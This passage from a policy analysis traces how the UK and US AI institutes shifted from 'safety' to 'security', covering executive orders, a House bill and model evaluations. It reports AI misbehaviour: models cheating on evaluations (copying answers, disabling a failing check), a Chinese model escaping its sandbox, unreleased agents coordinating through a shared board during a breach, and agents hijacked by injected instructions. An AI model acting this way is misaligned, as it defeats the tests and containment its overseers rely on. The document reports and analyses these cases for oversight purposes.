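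The next day the institute published a study of how well people can oversee AI systems. Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used pre-release tests of models to track the properties that make this monitoring possible. It found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. AISI's accompanying post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), said that "Alignment is not solved" and called monitoring a priority research area.

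The institute can publish such warnings but cannot make companies act on them. In October 2026, after a commitment by the prime minister, it took on a role in developing principles and standards for the most capable systems. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks are now emerging earlier, while companies are still developing their models. But it adds that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements", which has been the case since 2023.

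### The share of published work

AISI lists 72 blog posts between the renaming and 26 October 2026. Their titles and summaries allow a rough division by main subject.

| Main subject | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, cyber capability and safeguards | 20 | 28% |
| Loss of control, alignment and oversight | 17 | 24% |
| Social effects | 8 | 11% |
| Testing methods and tools | 12 | 17% |
| Partnerships, announcements and general subjects | 15 | 21% |

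Some posts fit in two rows, so the figures could shift by a few points. Loss of control still takes up nearly as much of the list as misuse. The nine posts mainly about cyber capability all date from 2026, which suggests that the institute was responding more to stronger models than to its new name.

The institute published little specifically about loss of control before its renaming, which makes the later increase clearer. Of the 25 posts it listed between February 2024 and the renaming, only the August 2024 plan for safety cases is mainly about the subject. The count rises to two if it includes a republished study on automating AI research. The institute was not ignoring loss of control, since several of the other early posts describe general tests that covered autonomy among other things.

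Blog posts are a poor measure of the AI Security Institute's effort, however, and probably overstate loss of control's share of its work. The institute said in its agenda that its work was too sensitive for it to publish all its methods and aims, and it gave no details of its research on dual-use science. Work on weapons and cyber-attacks is more likely to stay secret than a proof about honest AI, so misuse may take up a much larger share of staff time than of blog posts. Secrecy explains the increase since 2024 less well, because the institute was already handling sensitive material then.

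## The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025

In June 2025 the United States removed "safety" from its institute's name but did not add "security". Security appears instead in the list of tasks that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave the new Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The list does not include loss of control, but that had not been in the institute's public remit in 2023 either, so the American institute had less to drop on this point than the British one.

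### Job cuts and new research terms

For a few months it was unclear whether the institute would survive. In February 2025, when job cuts threatened NIST, Brad Carson, head of the AI policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Axios (2025) that losing so many technical employees would "gravely undermine" American leadership in AI. Lutnick's earlier praise for NIST's AI work gave some reason for hope. At his confirmation hearing, he said the agency had "some of the greatest scientists in the world", according to Fortune (2025).

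NIST changed its vocabulary before the institute was renamed. In early March it sent a new research agreement to members of the institute's consortium, the outside scientists who work with it. WIRED broke the story, and EMEA Tribune reprinted it as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. NIST had deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and it now asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". It had also deleted work on tools for tracing where content comes from and for labelling synthetic content. The earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to find and fix model biases related to gender, race, age or wealth, as B&T noted.

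Other outlets made the change sound more drastic. B&T wrote that NIST had told scientists to "avoid considering" the three subjects, and Biometric Update wrote that scientists had to remove all references to the subjects from their objectives. WIRED's version is the safest to rely on, because the others appear to derive from it and because removing a phrase from a list of skills does not forbid the research. In April, *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported separately that the order to remove "ideological bias" had begun to reach government scientists and their partners.

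The institute's tasks in 2023 had included work on watermarking and algorithmic discrimination, so NIST was already dropping the social side of that work three months before Lutnick changed the institute's name. NIST deleted "AI safety" in the same edit as "AI fairness", while the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute. This suggests that officials now saw the two phrases as parts of one political programme.

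### Lutnick's six tasks

Lutnick announced the new centre on 3 June in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The word "safety" appears there only in the institute's old name. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The centre would stay inside NIST and be industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI.

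The center's first task was to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help companies develop voluntary standards. This is close to what the Commerce Department promised in 2023, which was standards for "safety, security, and testing", but the new description omits "safety".

The second task kept the core of the old institute's testing. The centre would make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. It would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". All three examples concern misuse. The list is open-ended, but an official who read "demonstrable" strictly could exclude loss of control. Testers could already show that a model helped someone attack a computer, while a model's permanent escape from its operators was still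 only a prediction in June 2025. A looser reading could still include loss of control, because testers can demonstrate some of the skills an escape would need, as the UK institute had done that spring with its self-replication tests.

Third, the centre would compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign systems and assess the state of international competition, work that is as much economic intelligence as risk assessment.

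The fourth task was to look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems, including "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that someone can use later. This is the only line in the announcement about an AI system secretly doing harm, and it applies only to adversaries' systems. Commerce officials had in mind something a hostile government plants in a model. Alignment researchers worry that hidden misbehaviour could also arise in training without anyone intending it, as easily in an American model as in a Chinese one. In its introduction, the department also promised to find "vulnerabilities and threats" in American systems. That promise could cover a deceptive American model, but none of the six tasks is to look for one.

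The centre's fifth task was to develop tests with other parts of government, including the departments of defence, energy and homeland security and the intelligence agencies. The British institute had gained similar partners.

Finally, the centre would represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" and work for American dominance of international AI standards. This is the strangest addition, because the office that tests companies' models for dangers would also argue against foreign rules for the same companies. The British institute depends on AI companies' cooperation, but Kyle had not asked it to argue on their behalf.

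In the institute's strategic vision of May 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce based its work on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. The slogan was "Safety fosters innovation". Under Lutnick, the department described the new centre as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science", a phrase that keeps innovation and science but leaves out safety. Both administrations wanted America to help write the world's rules for AI, but the 2024 officials wanted to do so with partners who upheld "human rights, safety, and trust".

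Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, said in March 2024 that its vision centred on reducing risks from models, with a focus on watermarking. Lutnick's list of tasks does not include watermarking, privacy or discrimination. It is clearer that the institute dropped these three subjects than that it dropped loss of control.

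### Continuity or contradiction

Carson, who had feared mass dismissals in February, welcomed the change. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quotes him calling it a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He pointed to the centre's work on model evaluation and security vulnerabilities, and said lawmakers now had to give it enough resources and authority.

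In an opinion piece listed by Harvard Kennedy School, Carvao (2025) found Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory", because Lutnick wanted AI systems to meet national security standards but also said that these standards would not limit innovators.

Lutnick may have meant that earlier officials had passed off censorship as national security, and that he would enforce only limits that really served national security. But it is unclear which limits he was lifting, because the institute had no power to regulate. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let it test their models, and the new centre would also work by agreement.

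Carson and Carvao disagree less than it seems because they were discussing different things. Carson was talking about the testing, most of which remained, at least on paper, while Carvao was talking about the emphasis, which he saw moving from safety to "secure innovation". Neither mentioned loss of control in these remarks.

A harsher critic in Tech Policy Press described a decade-long decline in official language, from "ethical" AI through "trustworthy", "responsible" and "safe" to "secure", and argued that the new centre was abandoning values altogether. But the critic also noted that a working group on society and technology had earlier become one on safety and security. So well before Lutnick removed the word "safety", the people who cared most about discrimination had seen it as pushing their subject aside.

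### What the AI Action Plan asked for

Seven weeks later, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which told the centre to study Chinese frontier models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and, where appropriate, to publish the results. "Alignment" here means political agreement, not the technical sense of the word. The same part of the plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. The plan also told the centre to help gather intelligence on foreign AI projects.

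Other tasks were closer to the old institute's work. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the centre was to evaluate the national security risks of frontier models with their developers, and to help bring AI into the standards and practices of teams that respond to cyber incidents. It was also to write guidelines for federal agencies that want to run their own evaluations. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) of the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, welcomed the plan's national security section for recognising that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future".

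The plan paid more attention to the risk of losing control of AI than Lutnick's statement had. Its introduction promises to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI" as well as misuse and theft. One section calls for investment in "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs", though it does not call this work safety. Interpretability means working out what goes on inside a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation considered this section central to the plan and argued that it was a national security problem if even developers could not explain why a model gave a particular answer.

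### Testing Chinese models

The centre's best-known publication is *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which NIST released on 30 September 2025. It compares three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Some of the benchmarks were public, and the centre had built others with universities and federal agencies.

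The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. In security tests using a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

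Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The jailbreaking figures support a warning to businesses about building on DeepSeek. But they come from one technique, and an attacker may need only one that works, so the American models' 8% figure doesn't guarantee their safety.

The next DeepSeek evaluation was harder to use as an advertisement. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the scores, the centre borrowed a method from school testing, in which each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*. The chance that the model solves the task is then

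p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The centre estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fitted its results, and put the abilities on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving.

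The centre estimated that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied about two months. The centre's estimate deserves more trust because the centre committed to its benchmarks in advance and included two that were not public. But the estimated lag still depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but scored 32% against 71% in cyber.

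In 2025 the centre found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. The centre published the 2026 result even though it favoured a Chinese model, which is some evidence of its independence at the time.

On 23 July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published a third evaluation, *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It covered only cyber-attacks. One test measured how far models could get in turning each of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into a working attack. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of its choice on the target. The most capable models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

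The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. The network had no active defenders and a planted way in, so the testers concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had initial access.

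The range of subjects in these published evaluations shrank.

| Subject | DeepSeek, September 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cyber ability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cost | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hijacking | Yes | No | No |
| Safeguards against misuse | Yes | No | Yes, for cyber |
| Communist Party narratives | Yes | No | No |
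| Deception or loss of control | No | No | No |

Kimi K3's narrow treatment is understandable because the testers had a difficult hosting setup and called the results preliminary. The missing results on party narratives are more surprising, since the Action Plan had specifically called for those results.

### Hijacked agents and cheating models

Agents are AI systems that use tools, such as a web browser or an email account, to carry out tasks for a user. An attacker can hijack an agent by giving it instructions that divert it from the user's task. In the 2025 evaluation, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

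This is AI security in the narrow sense, and the centre has continued to work on it. CAISI has written about competitions in which participants invent new attacks on AI models, and its agent standards initiative aims to make agents "function securely on behalf of" users. The centre and the UK institute also tested OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said the work with NIST gave it insights into two new vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop. A hijacked agent acts against its user's wishes because another person has taken control of it, so the remedy is to keep that person out.

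The centre came closest to addressing misbehaviour by models themselves in a December 2025 write-up by Hamin and Edelman. They used a language model to search records of past evaluations for cheating, which they defined as a model solving a task "in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement". People then checked each successful case.

OpenAI's GPT-5 was supposed to break into a practice system to find a secret string of text, but it searched the internet for other people's solutions and copied the answer. GPT-4o was asked to make a server hang by exploiting a particular software flaw. Instead, it sent the server endless random data until it stopped responding. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, was asked to repair a program in which an internal check was failing, and it disabled the check.

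Successful cheating was rare. It accounted for 4.8% of the logs on a private set of tasks about known software flaws, and for 0.3% or less in each category of cheating on the two other benchmarks. These are lower bounds, because the search could miss cases. CAISI found that failed attempts were much more common. In one comparison, all 14 models tried at least once to guess the secret string, and none succeeded.

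Hamin and Edelman treated cheating by models as a problem for testers. If a model can get a high score without the skill being tested, the score misleads people who rely on it, so they recommended closing loopholes and writing clearer rules. They did not ask whether the models knew they were breaking the rules or, as the UK institute did in July 2026, whether the models would admit it. Transcripts of the cheating could also be evidence about alignment, and a centre with loss of control in its remit would have had a reason to examine them for that evidence.

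The centre and its British counterpart share methods. The centre contributed to a paper with British colleagues on how to search evaluation transcripts, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. But none of the summaries in NIST's list of the centre's publications to mid-2026 mentions deception, self-replication or resistance to shutdown, though unpublished work may cover them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, cites two sources who said that the centre was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden. It also identifies Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's models, as the centre's "head of AI safety", although the centre's name no longer includes "safety".

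### The order to stop publishing

In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes this to a Wall Street Journal story that cited several people familiar with the matter. A week earlier, Executive Order 14409 had put other agencies in charge of a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities.

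Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June asking them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He accepted that the National Security Agency had expertise the government needed, but argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and discourages businesses from using insecure Chinese models.

In August, the Democratic congressman Khanna wrote to Lutnick to complain that the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, and quoted the instruction in the administration's own Action Plan (Khanna, 2026). The June order cannot fully explain that omission, because the DeepSeek report of 1 May had already left the subject out. The halt was also not total, since the Kimi K3 assessment came out in July.

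Khanna also raised a case that looks much more like loss of control. During third-party testing in August, Kimi K3 had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and reached the open internet. Khanna quoted a researcher who said that the model would pursue a goal "by any means necessary". When he asked Lutnick about the escape, he grouped it with "security vulnerabilities" and "cyber-incidents", which shows that a model's escape can be treated as a security matter in Washington, at least when the model is Chinese.

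### Leaders, money and the White House

The centre also lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The article also cites a report that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman became acting head while remaining director of NIST.

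The centre still had no permanent director in November, when the Associated Press reported on it in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). By then its name had changed a second time, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, although most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States. Transformer's figure for 2026 is about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years.

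The centre also had little influence. It seems to have tested the technology days before the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, but Transformer found that its results had little effect on the decision, which presidential advisers and business leaders were fighting over. In May the Commerce Department had removed a web page about the centre's testing agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft, without explanation. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes its agreement as a way to anticipate "national security and public safety risks". Microsoft was still using the word "safety" for work that the government preferred to describe as security.

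Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both are possible, but outsiders would find it hard to detect interference in reports that the centre no longer publishes. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

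## The June 2026 US order that defines frontier AI by cyber capability

On 2 June 2026, while the centre at NIST was losing influence, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, the lead role in assessing advanced AI models. The order turned the vocabulary of security into an operating rule, under which a model qualifies for special government attention if it is good enough at hacking. The Federal Register's official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not contain the word "safety".

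The order followed Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because the model was good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. By May, spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate such models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). An early draft asked companies to give the government 90 days of access to a new model. Trump abandoned that draft and signed one that asks for up to 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

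### Benchmark, threshold and designation

The process starts with a classified benchmark of the "advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop it. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". NIST has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention the centre.

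The director of the NSA then makes the "determination", after consulting other officials. The wording could mean either setting the threshold or judging each model against it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) interprets it as deciding which models qualify. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not learn its model's result. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), objected that this step "isn't voluntary at all", because companies can neither see the benchmark nor contest the result.

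Developers' cooperation around the designation is voluntary. They can ask the government whether a model they are still building qualifies. They can also give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen their own defences. The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, which may come well before the public one.

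A final clause says that none of this may be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement in any case without a statute, and the order invokes none.

Most of the remaining text is about defending computer networks. It includes a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, and help for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which might get access to covered models. The designation therefore marks a model as a useful defensive tool as well as a possible danger. The order contains no instructions for officials who find that a model is too dangerous to release.

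In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, described the order as part of an "apparent shift in focus" from AI safety to AI security. It gave aligning AI with human values as an example of safety and protecting AI from cyberattacks as an example of security. The shift is real, but the security example doesn't fit the order well, because the benchmark measures how well a model could attack other systems. Attacks of that kind fall under the broad sense of security that governments adopted in 2025.

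On 5 June, Trump issued a related memorandum that retained the concern about control. It requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The order has no equivalent requirement for models that companies release to everyone else.

### Three imagined models

Suppose the benchmark runs from 0 to 100 and a model needs 70 to qualify. (The real scale and threshold are secret.) Three companies are each about to release a model.

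| Imagined model | What makes it dangerous | Cyber score | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking model | It can break into well-defended networks | 85 | Yes |
| Weapons model | It gives expert help with making a biological weapon | 30 | No |
| Evasive model | It deceives its operators and works around their attempts to correct it | 50 | No |

The omission of the weapons model is surprising because Lutnick had given the centre both biosecurity and cybersecurity tasks a year earlier. The centre could still test it under its voluntary agreements, but the order gives nobody a reason to do so.

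The evasive model is harder for any cyber benchmark to identify, because the benchmark measures how well a model can hack when asked, and this model is dangerous for what it does without being asked. Lowering the threshold to 45 would include it, but only because of its hacking skill, and would also include many obedient models with the same skill.

A general-purpose model that is excellent at hacking is probably also strong in biology and at deceiving people, so a cyber threshold may catch many of the models that worry people for other reasons. Officials with 30 days' access could also run other tests, since the order does not forbid them. The gap in coverage matters most for specialised models and for models whose hacking skill falls just short of the threshold.

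The timing of the review is another weakness for addressing loss of control. The review period is tied to release, but a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. The America First Policy Institute calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole". It proposes covering systems at any stage of development once they match or exceed their developer's best result on the classified benchmark. This would give the government earlier warning, but still only of hacking ability.

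OpenAI had an incident of this sort shortly before Trump signed the order. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the company's researchers traced a breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to tests of an unreleased model in early May. AI agents that were struggling with security tasks began leaving one another notes in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a message board where the agents shared partial exploits and handed over work. A model with those skills might well qualify under the benchmark, but the agents were coordinating before any review tied to the model's release would have begun.

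The order also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into computers. This is a sensible rule for misuse, but it assumes someone intended to break in.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and many people had expected to read the framework. The official replied that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

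The next day, officials went through the framework with a group of companies at the White House, and those present agreed to it, according to Nolan. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reports that the framework applies only to closed models that are both state-of-the-art and a national security risk. The framework apparently defines neither term.

If this account is right, the framework changes the results for the three imagined models. Officials could count the weapons model as a national security risk, and perhaps the evasive model too, if each was state-of-the-art. But the hacking model would no longer count if its developer published its weights for anyone to download. The framework's vague definition can include loss of control, which a precise cyber test excludes, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply it that way.

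Excluding open-weight models leaves out the Chinese systems that concern Washington most, including Kimi K3. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. An unnamed source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting the government's goodwill, which China does not care about. The administration also had a commercial reason to treat open models leniently. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross wanted American open models to become a leading choice worldwide, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

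Under one reported provision, companies would keep the model in a high-security environment during the review, log who used it and limit employees' access. Nolan took this to include the developer's own staff. The provision would restrict internal use for at most 30 days. Officials also reportedly asked for models as close to release as possible, and by then a company may have been using its model for a while.

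Little is known about whether the programme is running. On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models", but did not name any company that had submitted one. Defense One pointed out that "access" could just mean using a company's product. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers.

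### Voluntary in name

The government intervened in two releases before the framework existed. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. According to an Anthropic source quoted by Axios, officials had helped test Fable and had explicitly approved its release. They then phoned and cited a "national security threat" without giving details.

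Two weeks later OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). It received approval for a broad launch in July, and the administration later lifted the restrictions affecting Anthropic's models.

These cases drew criticism from both left and right. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes the export controls as an implicit threat to every other developer. On the right, *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post published by the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, expected something "more arbitrary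 and burdensome" than Biden's policy. The Center for American Progress accepted that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wanted Congress to require disclosure and give companies access to the courts.

The order also had supporters. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, applauded its focus on AI security, according to a news report reposted by asapdba. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, praises the benchmark as a sturdier basis for reviewing models than anything in Biden's order, and one on which a later government could build mandatory rules. That is a fair point about hacking, but mandatory rules built on this benchmark alone would still let the weapons model and the evasive model through.

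Much of the criticism was about secrecy and presidential power. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if "only tech companies know what's in the rulebook". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted AI to be overseen by a civilian agency whose work people could see and question. The British defence think tank RUSI, in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, warned that a small group was deciding, "in the register of national security", who may use these models. The narrowness of the test drew less attention, although AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* notes that the leaked details did not seem to address many of the core concerns about AI safety.

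### The House bill on the US centre

Congress was meanwhile considering a broader security remit for the centre that the order had passed over. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act on 18 June with Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and three other members. The bill would establish the centre in law for the first time, so that a commerce secretary could no longer abolish it at will. It would also rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials CAISI. In the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the entry for the table of contents still has "Standards" in place of "Security".

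The word "safety" does not appear in this text either. The centre's first duty would be to improve security measures and reduce the risk of misuse. The text lists seven threats, all of them security problems in the engineering sense, among them jailbreaks, tampering with models, data leaks, model theft by extraction, and hidden instructions that hijack a model. The centre would also test models, by voluntary agreement, for risks to national or economic security, including cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

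The hacking model and the weapons model would therefore fall within the centre's remit. No provision specifically addresses the evasive model, but vaguer ones could cover it. The centre would assess any "security vulnerability, flaw, or malign foreign activity" that results from AI systems, and would support standards for their reliability and interpretability. Unlike Lutnick's fourth task, the provision on flaws is not limited to adversaries' systems.

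On 25 June the House Science Committee moved the bill a little further in this direction. According to the committee, members added research on interpretability, standards for AI agents, and an instruction to assess trends in "autonomous artificial intelligence research and development". The last addition comes closest to addressing loss of control, because people could understand AI systems less well if other AI systems develop them. An amendment on child safety assessments was withdrawn.

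The bill is more open than the order because it would require the centre to publish its definition of a "covered" AI system, whereas the NSA's threshold is classified. The centre's director could still choose whether to publish evaluations, and could not release a company's information without consent. The centre would have no power to regulate.

The bill would give the centre $20 million a year, twice what Congress had appropriated for 2026. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called the figure in his own bill "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. The bill would also let the centre hire no more than 15 experts on special pay, and would expire after five years.

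The committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0. In its release on the vote, Foushee's office described the centre as "previously named the U.S. AI Safety Institute" and mentioned cooperation with other countries' "safety institutes" (Office of Congresswoman Foushee (2026)). AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026*, which tracks the bill, lists no action after the committee vote. If the bill does not pass both chambers before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

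## The September 2026 US order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence"

The House bill would keep "AI" in the centre's name. On 29 September 2026, three months after the committee approved the bill, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the term. The White House's executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) replaces "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence", or "SI". It changed the word for the technology, whereas the earlier renamings had changed the word for what officials were worried about. People who fear human extinction had long used the new term for the machines they fear.

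On the same day, six companies signed an agreement with the White House that comes closer to describing loss of control than anything the administration had asked of AI developers before.

### What the order covers

*Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the name change to July 2025, when Trump said at the launch of the AI Action Plan that he could not stand anything "artificial". At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, he announced that all US documents would replace "artificial" with "super". A State Department official then told American diplomats to make the change in their documents and remarks. Trump also polled his followers online, and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports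 that the order cites no other consultation.

The order applies to every executive department and agency. According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), it covers official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents. Existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old wording. The policy applies only "to the maximum extent permitted by law", and an executive order cannot control the wording that Congress, the states or private companies use.

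Where the order applies, the government also "will not acknowledge" the old terms. This is hard to follow literally, because the order defines "super intelligence" as whatever an existing US statute calls "artificial intelligence". Officials therefore still need the old term's legal definition to know what the new one means.

The statute describes a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". A spam filter fits that description as well as a frontier model does, so both are now "super intelligence" in federal documents. The legal test for what counts as AI has not changed. The test is also based on objectives that people set, whereas the worry about loss of control is that a system may end up pursuing others. A misaligned model would still meet the definition, since its developers gave it objectives in training,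 but the definition does not distinguish it from an obedient one.

The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and to advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. The deadline fell on 28 November. On 6 December Giella still gave the statutory definition as the meaning of "super intelligence". Kratsios may nonetheless have delivered a proposal, since that alone would not change the order or the law.

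### The centre's second renaming

The US centre changed its name again after the order. By November, when the Associated Press reported on its staff, it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The June 2025 renaming had already removed "Safety". The new name also dropped "AI", put "Innovation" before "Standards", and added "Advancing".

Stanciuc and Giella mention no new tasks for the centre in their accounts of the order, so the six that Lutnick set in 2025 presumably still apply. The second renaming therefore looks much more superficial than the first, which came with a new list of duties. It may also be less durable, because the House bill would give the centre another name by law if Congress passed it, and a statute takes precedence over the order.

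On 13 November, about six weeks after the order, the Pentagon announced a new name for its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to match the government's new term, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

### How far agencies have complied

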